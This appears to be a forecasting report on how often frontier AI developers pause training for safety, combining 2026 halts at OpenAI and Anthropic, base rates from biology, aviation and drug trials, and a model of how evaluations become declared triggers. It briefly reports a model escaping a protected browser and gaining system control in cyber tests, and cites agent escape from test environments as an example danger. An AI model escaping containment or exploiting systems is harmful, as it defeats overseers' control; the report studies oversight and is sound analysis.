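This was the broadest halt of the year, and it came close to a full pause. OpenAI said it had paused all other training, evaluation and inference (running a model) with tool use for its most capable models. But "with tool-use" may apply to training and evaluation as well as inference, and the company later reported resuming only RL training and internal inference, so pretraining, which needs no tools, may never have stopped. The large RL run that had restarted on 28 August presumably stopped again, unless it had already finished.

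Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that it would not resume training the model involved in the incident. OpenAI did not describe this run as its largest, but a similar decision about a developer's largest run in 2027 would settle the model question, because an abandoned run would meet any 30-day threshold.

### Anthropic's summer pause and the S-1

Anthropic's first halt is the least well documented of the six. In August the company disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. Fortune reported that the pause lasted several weeks, but the start and restart dates are not public. "Several weeks" could mean 20 days or 40, so the episode counts as a halt but doesn't help us estimate how long halts last.

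Anthropic mentioned the same pause in its S-1 of 26 October, the filing that first disclosed its pretraining delay of more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, which draws on Reuters, adds that the company wanted to protect its intellectual property as well as its model weights. It also reports that Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue. The warning appeared in a risk factors section of about 94 pages, longer than the one in an earlier, confidential version seen by Reuters.

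The count below treats the two reported delays as one, because they are probably the same. Both accounts concern the pretraining of a new frontier model, and both give the security of model weights as a main reason. If so, Anthropic told investors about the delay in October, before it began in November. Hindustan Times, however, describes the delay as if it were over. If it was, Anthropic had already completed one month-long delay by October and began another in November.

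### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Amodei's essay of 30 November contains the fullest account, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and could extend the delay. Research and development continue on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

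The delay may have lasted much less than six weeks so far. By 4 December it had lasted 33 days if Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, but only four if it had planned to start on 30 November. Calling this a month-long halt therefore still depends partly on the company's plans.

Readers have disagreed about how to interpret the delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, in which case it would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The company has not published its earlier schedule or any figure for idle computing capacity. AI schedules also slip for ordinary reasons, as Anthropic's did with Opus 3.5 in 2024. Another commenter, Heather A. Cam, noted that the delay would end close to the seating of a new Congress and feared it was a feint. Cam's suspicion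 concerns motive, and no evidence about the training run supports it.

There is also evidence that the delay was a precaution that took substantial resources. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and Mathur reports that the next group, of more than 100, includes some senior technical leaders. Moving people off pretraining slows the next run regardless of its official start date. The company also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own. Of two other commenters on StanislavKrym's post, Afterimage thought that Anthropic would not sacrifice trust for such a minor gain, and Jacob Young expected a whistleblower if such a public claim were false.

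Most of this evidence shows that the security work is real, but not that the run would otherwise have begun in November, which is the point in dispute. The S-1 is more direct evidence, because in it Anthropic told investors, who can sue if misled, that it had chosen to delay the run. Anthropic made that statement five weeks before Amodei cited the delay in calling for legislation. But the filing gives no original start date that an outsider could check.

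The most likely explanation is that the postponement was real, but Anthropic lost less than it would have by sitting idle for six weeks, because its staff and chips had other useful work. The delay would count under the model question whether it was a sacrifice or a convenience, because the question accepts an executive's on-record statement as evidence. The forecast, however, depends on which it was. If Anthropic gave up something valuable, its next halt depends on whether its leaders are willing to do so again. If the delay was convenient, similar announcements could become common whenever a schedule has slack.

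### Release holds and the months without a pause

Several other cases of restraint do not count as pauses because training continued. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone would have been able to download. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that Altman wanted more safety checks because the company could not take the model back once it was released.

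Holds on internal use belong in the same group. UA.News reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model while it did further testing and strengthened its monitoring. OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, then restored limited access after testing new safeguards. Such holds don't stop a training run, though they may slow research because developers use their models to help build the next ones.

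Estimating a rate also requires counting the months without a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No developer is known to have done so, or to have halted training for safety in the almost three years after those six months. Forkast called OpenAI's hold the first time a frontier developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns. Axios wrote more cautiously that the Astra slowdown "could be" the first prompted by cyber risk. A company might have stopped a run earlier without disclosing it.

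### From episodes to a rate

The natural unit of exposure is the developer-month, meaning one developer observed for one month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each contribute 39 developer-months from April 2023, just after the open letter, through June 2026. xAI, which was announced in July 2023, contributes 36. Together they give 4 × 39 + 36 = 192 developer-months with no known halt. From July to November 2026, the five developers add 5 × 5 = 25 developer-months, with four episodes.

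Dividing four by 25 gives a rate but not its uncertainty, while a Gamma-Poisson estimate gives both. It assumes that halts occur independently at a constant but unknown rate (the Poisson part) and describes beliefs about that rate with a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After k halts in T developer-months, the parameters become a + k and b + T, and the mean estimate of the rate is (a + k) / (b + T). The calculations here start from a = 0.5 and b = 0, a standard neutral choice known as the Jeffreys prior, which amounts to adding half a halt to the observed count.

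For the months since July 2026, the mean rate is (0.5 + 4) / 25 = 0.18 halts per developer-month. For the earlier months it is 0.5 / 192, or about 0.003, and for the whole period 4.5 / 217, or about 0.021.

The model question concerns only month-long delays of the largest run. The table counts one, Anthropic's, assuming it lasts as long as announced. The final column gives the chance of at least one such delay among five developers in a year (60 developer-months), calculated as 1 − (T / (T + 60))^(k + 0.5), where T is the number of developer-months observed and k is the number of delays. For the whole period, this is 1 − (217 / 277)^1.5, or 31 per cent.

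| Period | Developer-months | Halts of any kind | Rate (95% interval) | Month-long delays of the largest run | Rate (95% interval) | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to June 2026 | 192 | 0 | 0.003 (0 to 0.013) | 0 | 0.003 (0 to 0.013) | 13% |
| July to November 2026 | 25 | 4 | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.38) | 1 | 0.06 (0.004 to 0.19) | 84% |
| Whole period | 217 | 4 | 0.021 (0.006 to 0.044) | 1 | 0.007 (0.0005 to 0.022) | 31% |

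A single doubtful case changes these figures a lot. If OpenAI's summer hold also passed 30 days, or if the S-1 described a separate delay, the count is two, and the yearly chance rises to 95 per cent on the recent rate and 46 per cent on the pooled one. If Anthropic starts its run early and OpenAI's hold fell short of 30 days, the count is zero, and the chance drops to 46 per cent on the recent rate and 11 per cent on the pooled one.

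The intervals are wider than the spread of estimates from different counts. With one delay counted, the 95 per cent interval for the recent rate corresponds to a yearly chance of between 23 per cent and near certainty, and the interval for the pooled rate corresponds to 3 to 73 per cent.

Pooling all 217 developer-months into one rate is hard to defend for halts in general. If the rate had been constant, the chance that all four episodes would fall in the last 25 developer-months would be (25 / 217)^4, or about 1 in 5,700. The evidence of a change is much weaker for month-long delays of the largest run, because there is only one case, and at a constant rate it would have a 25 in 217 chance, or about 12 per cent, of falling in the recent period.

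The recent rate is biased upward because the later period was chosen to start in July 2026, when the first halt happened. Starting the count on 20 July and excluding the episode that began that day leaves three episodes in about 22 developer-months and lowers the mean from 0.18 to 0.16. The correction is small for halts in general but matters more for month-long delays, because it excludes OpenAI's hold, which may have lasted more than 30 days.

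The episodes were not independent. OpenAI's September pause came after its summer security work had failed to close every gap, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both responding to the same surge in their models' capabilities. Every episode so far has been at one of these two companies, which suggests that the other three developers may have a lower rate. But if all five were equally likely to halt, four episodes would fall on two developers or fewer about 23 per cent of the time, so it is too early to set separate rates with any confidence.

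A forecaster can also give the earlier months partial weight. Counting each as a quarter of a month gives 48 + 25 = 73 developer-months, and one delay in that time implies a yearly chance of 59 per cent. The quarter is an assumption, based on the view that 2023 and 2024 are a poor but still useful guide to 2027 because models were then far less able to break into other systems. A yearly chance between about 30 and 80 per cent is defensible on the pause record alone.

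### How long halts last

Some forecasters may prefer to estimate the chance of any halt first, then the share of halts that last more than 30 days. That share is hard to estimate because two of the halts had not ended when last observed. Their durations are right-censored, which means an outsider knows only that each halt exceeded some length. Dropping these cases would bias the share downwards, because long halts are the most likely to be unfinished.

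The Kaplan–Meier method includes unfinished halts. Each time a halt ends, the forecaster finds the fraction of halts then under way that continued and multiplies the estimate by that fraction. An unfinished halt counts as under way until the last day anyone observed it, and then drops out.

Five of the six halts have usable lengths. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and its summer RL pause lasted 14 days. Its hold on the largest run lasted 39 days if it began on 20 July. Some of its smaller workloads had been on hold for at least 43 days. Anthropic's pretraining delay had lasted at least four days by 4 December.

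Anthropic's delay drops out of the group on day 4, so four halts are under way on day 11. One ends that day, leaving three of the four, and another ends on day 14, leaving two of the three. No other halt ends before day 31, so the estimated share lasting more than 30 days is 3/4 × 2/3, or 50 per cent. If Anthropic's planned start was 1 November, its delay was still in the group on both dates, and the share is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60 per cent. If OpenAI's hold began on 7 August and lasted only 21 days, the two estimates fall to 25 and 40 per cent.

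Three cases delayed the largest run: OpenAI's hold, its September pause and Anthropic's delay. The same method puts the share of such delays that last more than 30 days anywhere from zero to 67 per cent, depending on the same two dates. This probably understates the share, because the method assumes that an unfinished halt is as likely to last as the others, and Anthropic said its delay would last at least six weeks. If it does last that long, and OpenAI's hold is dated from July, two of the three delays exceed 30 days. Even then, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying share runs from 18 to 96 per cent.

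The reasons for the halts are more informative than the percentages. OpenAI ended its two short pauses once it had repaired and tested its systems. The longer halts depended on more open-ended conditions: evidence of alignment for the largest run, migration to secure environments for the smaller workloads, and a higher standard of security and alignment at Anthropic. If a developer stops in 2027 to fix a specific flaw, a reasonable forecast is a pause of about two weeks, while a pause that lasts until the developer meets a new standard is much more likely to exceed a month.

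### What undisclosed pauses would change

Undisclosed pauses would make the true rate higher than the table shows. If developers disclosed only half of their halts, the recent rate would be about 0.36 per developer-month instead of 0.18. But the model question counts only halts disclosed by March 2028, so the observed rate is the right one to use as long as developers' disclosure habits don't change.

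Those habits probably changed in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI faced journalists and outside investigators, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Some of the jump in July may therefore reflect greater disclosure, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. At the recent rate, the 192 earlier developer-months would have contained about 35 halts. Even if developers had disclosed only one halt in ten, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 3 per cent.

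Secrecy also distorts the recorded lengths of halts. A developer can stop a run for five days without anyone outside noticing, whereas a long delay often shows up in a late model or a warning to investors. The known halts are therefore probably longer than halts in general, and the 50 per cent share is probably too high for halts overall. Secrecy lowers the count of halts, but some developers may inflate it by describing ordinary delays as safety delays, which can now earn a company praise and possibly a higher share price.

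## Base rates from other industries

Four episodes at two companies are too few to establish how often a serious event leads a developer to halt, or how long the halt lasts. Biologists, aircraft makers, oil companies and drug companies have faced such decisions for much longer. Their record can supplement the developers' own, provided the forecaster chooses cases by a rule rather than by how easily they come to mind.

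### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases, and the base rate is the share of them that had a given outcome. The safest way to build a reference class is to choose the triggering event first, such as a product under test killing a member of the public, and then list every case in which it occurred, whether or not a halt followed. A list built by starting with halts and tracing their causes includes only triggers that led to a halt.

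Suppose an industry has had 20 serious accidents. Companies halted after five of them, and three of those halts lasted more than a month, so the true chance that an accident leads to a long halt is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent. A forecaster who searches old newspapers finds all three long halts, because reporters covered them for months, but only one of the two short halts and three of the 15 accidents without a halt. In this list, three of the seven accidents led to a long halt, or 43 per cent, almost three times the true figure.

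The Boeing 737 MAX is a real case of the same distortion. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying after its first fatal crash, in October 2018, and grounded it after the second, in March 2019. A list of groundings would therefore leave out the first crash, which a list of crashes would include.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) covers four events that might have stopped research on making viruses more dangerous. Scientists paused some work after two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, and the US government paused funding after laboratory accidents in 2014. But when another bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China in 2013, US officials extended their existing review rules to cover it and did not pause research. A dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan led to a policy review but no general pause. Two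 of the four events therefore led to a pause, but most people would remember only those two.

The forecaster must also decide how broad the reference class should be. Voluntary halts by companies racing to develop the same technology would suit AI well but include hardly any cases, while all safety stoppages would include thousands, mostly product recalls and factory closures with little bearing on AI training. It is usually better to use several imperfect classes and check whether they give similar base rates.

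### Eight well-known halts

The halts below are all famous, so they are evidence about how long halts last and who ends them, but not about how often they happen.

| Halt | Trigger | Who ordered it | Announced length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fear that gene splicing could create dangerous microbes | Scientists, in an open letter | Open-ended, pending a review of hazards | Seven months |
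| H5N1 transmission studies, 2012 | Two teams made the virus transmissible between ferrets | 39 researchers | 60 days | About a year |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Accidents at US government laboratories | US government | Open-ended, pending a new policy | 38 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Second fatal crash | Aviation regulators | None | 20 months in the United States |
| Gulf of Mexico deepwater drilling, 2010 | Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill | US Interior Department | Six months | Four and a half months |
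| Uber self-driving tests, 2018 | A test car killed a pedestrian | Uber | None | Nine months |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | A driverless car dragged a pedestrian | Cruise, after California suspended its permits | None | Driverless service never resumed |
| Amazon face recognition for police, 2020 | Protests over policing | Amazon | One year | Extended indefinitely |

Only three of these halts had a stated length. Two ran longer than announced and one ended early. The others, which depended on a condition or had no stated end, all lasted at least seven months. Among AI developers' halts in 2026, those with open-ended conditions also lasted longer.

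### Research moratoria

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA technology, which joins genes from different species, was closer to a partial pause than a full one. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, it covered experiments that gave bacteria kinds of resistance they did not already have and experiments that linked animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked other scientists to hold off until "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and some of the open questions had been answered.

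The halt's end date is less clear than its start. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* dates the meeting where scientists discussed the hazards to 24–27 February 1975. The meeting concluded that research should go ahead under strict guidelines, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* dates to July 1976. Counting to the guidelines instead of the meeting would make the halt two years long rather than seven months.

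The library also reports that every researcher observed the moratorium, although many had protested, and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, could later enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, agrees that the researchers complied but doubts that the model would work as well for more recent disputes, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them. AI developers have far more money at stake than the biologists did in 1974, so the biologists' universal compliance is a poor guide to how AI developers would act in 2027.

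The pause in H5N1 research shows that a short halt can last much longer than planned. In January 2012, the researchers announced a 60-day pause to allow public discussion of their work. They extended it for almost eight months, after which three leading researchers called for work to resume, arguing that the conditions for restarting had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The pause lasted a year, about six times its planned length, before the group declared it over. NIH had held a workshop on draft funding rules only a month before the pause ended.

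The funding pause on gain-of-function research, which covered work that could make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, lasted even longer. It ran from 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The government's advisers delivered their recommendations in May 2016, and officials took another 19 months to turn them into binding rules. An AI pause could last for a similar period after the technical review ends if anyone outside the company has to approve the restart.

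The pause also applied to work that had not caused the accidents. Epstein notes that the 2014 incidents, which involved live anthrax samples, forgotten vials of smallpox and a contaminated flu culture, did not involve modifying viruses to make them more dangerous. A developer might likewise respond to a security breach by delaying its next large training run, even if that run was unrelated to the breach.

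### Halts ordered by regulators

Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX but let Boeing keep building it. The company continued production for ten months, storing the finished aircraft, then stopped in January 2020 for about four months. For AI, the grounding corresponds to a release hold and the production stop to a training pause.

The drilling moratorium was the only halt with a stated length that ended early. A federal court blocked the first order in June 2010, and the Interior Department issued a new one in July that was due to expire on 30 November. It lifted that order on 12 October. But the first new permit for the kind of well the department had halted came at the end of February 2011, so by that measure the halt lasted nine months.

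Drug trials provide much better statistics than these single cases because the data cover all applications, including those that went ahead without a hold. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to decide whether the trial is safe to begin and can impose a clinical hold if it has doubts. In the 2013 fiscal year, the agency's drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them (8.9 per cent) on hold. The agency most often cited manufacturing and quality problems as the reason. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

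*Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) identified 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs from 2016 to 2021. The median hold lasted 74 days when caused by toxicity and 108 days when caused by manufacturing problems. Part of this time is procedural, because the FDA can take up to 30 days to send its written explanation. A company may therefore spend the first month of a hold without a formal account of what it must fix, whereas an AI developer that halts its own training already knows why it did so.

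Public disclosures probably capture only a small part of all holds. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports 380 holds at the FDA's drug centre in the 2022 fiscal year, of which 121 were partial, and at least 198 in every earlier year back to 2011. Snyder and colleagues found an average of 6.5 cancer-drug holds a year. That would be all of them only if cancer drugs made up about 3 per cent of holds, but they are a much larger part of drug development than that. The missing holds may well have been shorter or less serious, in which case the medians are too high.

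### Companies that stopped on their own

Uber suspended its self-driving tests in every city the day after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state a week later. Toyota and Nvidia briefly paused their own road tests, but Waymo, a leading competitor, kept going. Uber resumed testing on public roads in December, but only in Pittsburgh.

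A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide two days later. It resumed supervised tests in 2024, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Because Cruise paused only after the regulator acted, its pause is weak evidence that firms stop voluntarily.

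Amazon's moratorium cost the least. In June 2020 the company barred police forces from using its face recognition software for a year, the same week IBM and Microsoft announced similar restrictions. In 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely. The software made up a tiny part of Amazon's sales, which may help explain why the halt lasted longer than first announced.

Chinese drug trials also provide a large record of voluntary halts. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2021) examined 9,542 trials registered from 2013 to 2019. Sponsors, the organisations responsible for the trials, suspended 298 (3.1 per cent), and regulators suspended none. Only 21 of the suspensions were for safety, about one in 13 of those with a recorded reason. Sponsors more often cited business strategy, problems with the trial's design or a drug that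 did not work.

Only about one trial in 450 stopped for safety reasons. The rate among trials that had a serious safety problem would be higher, because most trials presumably never had one. Sponsors cited ordinary business reasons far more often than safety, so a forecaster should be cautious about attributing an unexplained AI delay to safety.

Of the 21 trials halted for safety, 16 were still on hold at the time of the analysis, four had ended for good and one had restarted. Su and colleagues counted a trial as on hold unless its sponsor had expressly ended or resumed it, so sponsors had probably abandoned some of the 16 without recording it. A drug company can drop one product and continue with others, but an AI developer would find it much harder to abandon the run meant to produce its next leading model.

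### Pledges that no one enforces

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, is the best-known study of unenforced industry pledges. It covers Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association created in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and years of falling public trust. The association's roughly 180 members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

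King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, weighting emissions by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members reduced their emissions relative to their sector more slowly than non-members did. This difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test relied only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The study is good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that members did worse. The industry's total emissions still fell by nearly half, so companies can improve for reasons unrelated to a pledge.

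The nuclear power industry's safety association was backed by a regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. AI halt commitments are closer to Responsible Care, because each developer judges its own compliance. Embedded evaluators could change this, but they cannot order a halt.

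Climate targets are easier to score because they have a number and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Eighty-eight companies (9 per cent) missed their targets, another 320 (31 per cent) had targets that disappeared, and the remaining 633 (61 per cent) met theirs. A forecaster who ignored the targets that disappeared would calculate a success rate of 88 per cent (633 of 721) and overestimate how reliable companies are. Even 61 per cent may overstate their reliability, because the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020.

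Missing a target had few consequences. Lu (2025) reports that the media covered only three of the 88 failures and that the stock market did not react significantly. Companies have continued to make such pledges. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) finds that 84 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of the targets are at risk.

These figures don't measure the chance that a developer would honour a halt commitment, because companies can plan for an emissions target over years, whereas a developer may have to halt within days while its competitors carry on. The studies are more useful as a warning that promises can disappear, as Anthropic's original pause pledge did.

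### How closely the cases resemble AI training

| Group | Voluntary? | Did competitors stop? | Did revenue stop? | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research moratoria | Yes in 1974 and 2012; no in 2014 | Yes, nearly all affected researchers | Little commercial revenue; some grants | Partly, through publications and grants |
| Regulators' halts | No | All drillers did; Boeing's and drug companies' competitors did not | Aircraft deliveries did; existing oil wells kept producing | Yes for aircraft and rigs; often not for drug holds |
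| Single firms after an accident | Uber, yes; Cruise, only after losing its permits | A few, briefly | Little to lose | Yes, on public roads |
| Sales moratorium | Yes | IBM and Microsoft took similar steps | A very small product line | Barely |
| AI training halts of 2026 | Yes | No joint halt | No, existing models stayed on sale | Mostly through company statements |

Uber's halt is the closest match among the famous cases, because one company stopped developing a product that earned it almost nothing while its main competitor carried on. But Uber stopped after a death in public view, while the AI halts of 2026 followed security breaches and test findings, with no deaths. A developer would probably be less likely than Uber to stop for nine months after a breach or test finding.

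Revenue has the opposite effect. Boeing could not deliver aircraft during the grounding, whereas a developer that delays its next model can still sell access to its current ones. A training halt therefore costs less in its first weeks than most halts in other industries, but the cost rises when competitors release better models.

Snyder and colleagues found that a toxicity-related drug hold cut the market value of small and medium-sized biotechnology companies by a median of 15 per cent, while the median effect on large drug companies was zero. By the same logic, Google and Meta, which have large businesses outside AI, could bear a training halt more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet neither Google nor Meta has disclosed a halt, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay. Financial strength alone is therefore a poor predictor of which developer will halt training.

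### Two separate figures

A forecaster needs to estimate from this evidence both the chance of a halt after a serious trigger and the chance that a halt lasts more than a month. Combining the two estimates too early hides which one is uncertain.

The FDA's 8.9 per cent is a reasonable lower limit for the chance of a halt. It comes from all new applications, most of which gave no cause for alarm, so the rate after a serious finding should be higher. For an upper limit, the two 737 MAX crashes and Epstein's four events give three halts in six events, or 50 per cent. That is too high, since each history is well known only because of a halt. Excluding one halt from each history removes much of this bias and gives one halt in four events, or 25 per cent. With so few events, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 72 per cent.

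All eight halts in the earlier table lasted more than a month, but short halts seldom become famous. The drug holds give a lower figure. If a hold is equally likely to end on any given day, the chance that it lasts more than 30 days is 2^(−30/m), where m is the median length in days. Medians of 74 and 108 days give 75 and 82 per cent respectively. The true share among these holds is probably higher, because procedure makes a hold unlikely to end in its first weeks. But the unreported holds may have been shorter, so 75 per cent is a fair compromise.

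Multiplying 25 per cent by 75 per cent gives a chance of about 19 per cent that a serious trigger leads to a month-long halt. Because this figure is per trigger and includes partial pauses, it cannot be compared directly with the yearly chance of a month-long delay to a developer's largest run.

### Weighting them against the developers' record

One simple method treats the base rate from other industries as equivalent to w extra developer cases. If p is that base rate, n the number of actual developer cases, and k the number of those with the outcome, the combined estimate is (w × p + k) / (w + n). A forecaster who finds the other industries too different from AI can choose a low w.

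The developers' record has five usable cases for estimating how long a halt lasts. About half lasted more than 30 days if OpenAI's long hold began in July, so n is 5 and k is 2.5. To estimate the chance of a halt, the forecaster needs a count of serious triggers at AI developers, including those after which training continued. The table assumes ten triggers and four halts purely as an example.

| Weight on other industries | Chance of a halt after a trigger | Chance that a halt exceeds 30 days | Chance of both |
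|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 36% | 61% | 22% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% | 22% |

The weight hardly affects the final column, because the outside evidence lowers one figure and raises the other. The number of triggers matters far more. If the developers had 20 serious triggers and still only four halts, the chance of a halt at a weight of four would fall to 21 per cent and the chance of both to 13 per cent. A forecaster with limited time should therefore look for incidents after which training continued, instead of refining the weight.

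A weight of about four is reasonable for halts in general, but the right weight depends on who decides when work resumes. Boeing, the drug companies and the gain-of-function researchers had to satisfy someone else before resuming, which lengthened their halts. A developer that stops to repair its own systems can restart as soon as it is satisfied, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. The other industries deserve little weight in that case. If a government or an outside evaluator had to approve the restart, the other industries' record would be a better guide than the AI developers' own.

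## How an evaluation or incident becomes a declared trigger

A developer may miss a danger, or notice it and decide that it does not meet the developer's conditions for a halt. The number of triggers a forecaster should expect therefore depends on the developer's tests and judgement as well as on the danger itself.

### Four steps from a fact to a trigger

A declared trigger starts with a dangerous fact, such as a model being able to break into well-defended systems or an agent having escaped its test environment. A test, a monitor or an outsider then detects it, staff report it to their superiors, and someone with authority declares the condition met. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

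| Step | Name | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact exists | Existence probability | Capability trends, results for similar models, past incidents |
| Someone or something detects it | Detection probability | Difficulty of the tests, share of activity under monitoring, flaws that outsiders find |
| Staff report it | Reporting probability | Alert rules, speed of past decisions, protection for whistleblowers |
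| Someone with authority declares the condition met | Declaration probability | Wording of the threshold, past borderline decisions, cost of declaring |

If the last three probabilities are 80, 90 and 50 per cent, a dangerous fact would become a declared trigger 36 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5).

A developer may also declare a trigger on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. If the existence probability is 20 per cent and the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent, the total chance of a declaration is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 11 per cent. False alarms account for more than a third of that total. They matter to the forecast because the model question counts a halt whether or not the danger was real.

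Reporting has the least public evidence, because outsiders rarely hear about findings that staff kept to themselves. In the best-documented case, reporting was fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company evaluated Astra over a few days, reached a conclusion one night based on those evaluations and expert assessments, and made a public statement the next day.

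### Astra and the Critical threshold

In that statement, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, which covers models that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or attack them, with little or no human help. OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September,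 OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

Once a model is Critical, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. On a strict reading, this duty began on 1 September. By then OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient and had restarted its largest run, so the formal declaration did not stop any large run. The company had imposed its restrictions 25 days earlier, on suspicion alone, which was more than the framework required at that point. But it let some Astra training continue. If it had declared the threshold reached in August, this might have broken its promise to halt development.

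For the trigger, 7 August is a better date than 1 September, because OpenAI changed what it allowed its staff to do on the day of the August statement. A forecaster who looks only for formal declarations would choose 1 September and conclude that OpenAI did not halt in response.

### Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's research threshold

For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic treated one weapons threshold as reached and the next as not reached. Neither finding led to a known training halt. OpenAI prepared for the High level in biology in June 2025 and treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Both times it strengthened its safeguards without a known halt. Reaching a lower threshold usually leads to extra safeguards, so a forecaster should not count every threshold finding as a likely halt.

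Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a harder case because the evidence is close to the threshold. Under the company's policy, one way to cross it is for AI to roughly double the rate of AI progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

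METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that Anthropic's own estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card, its safety report on the model, was a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

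METR's estimates are too uncertain to settle this dispute. Its main analysis found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty is log-normal, the chance that the true figure is above two is just under 40 per cent. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

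The answer also depends on how much of the speedup AI caused. Brinsa reports METR's subjective estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase by October. If progress had doubled overall, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic judges whether 1.8 is "roughly" a doubling.

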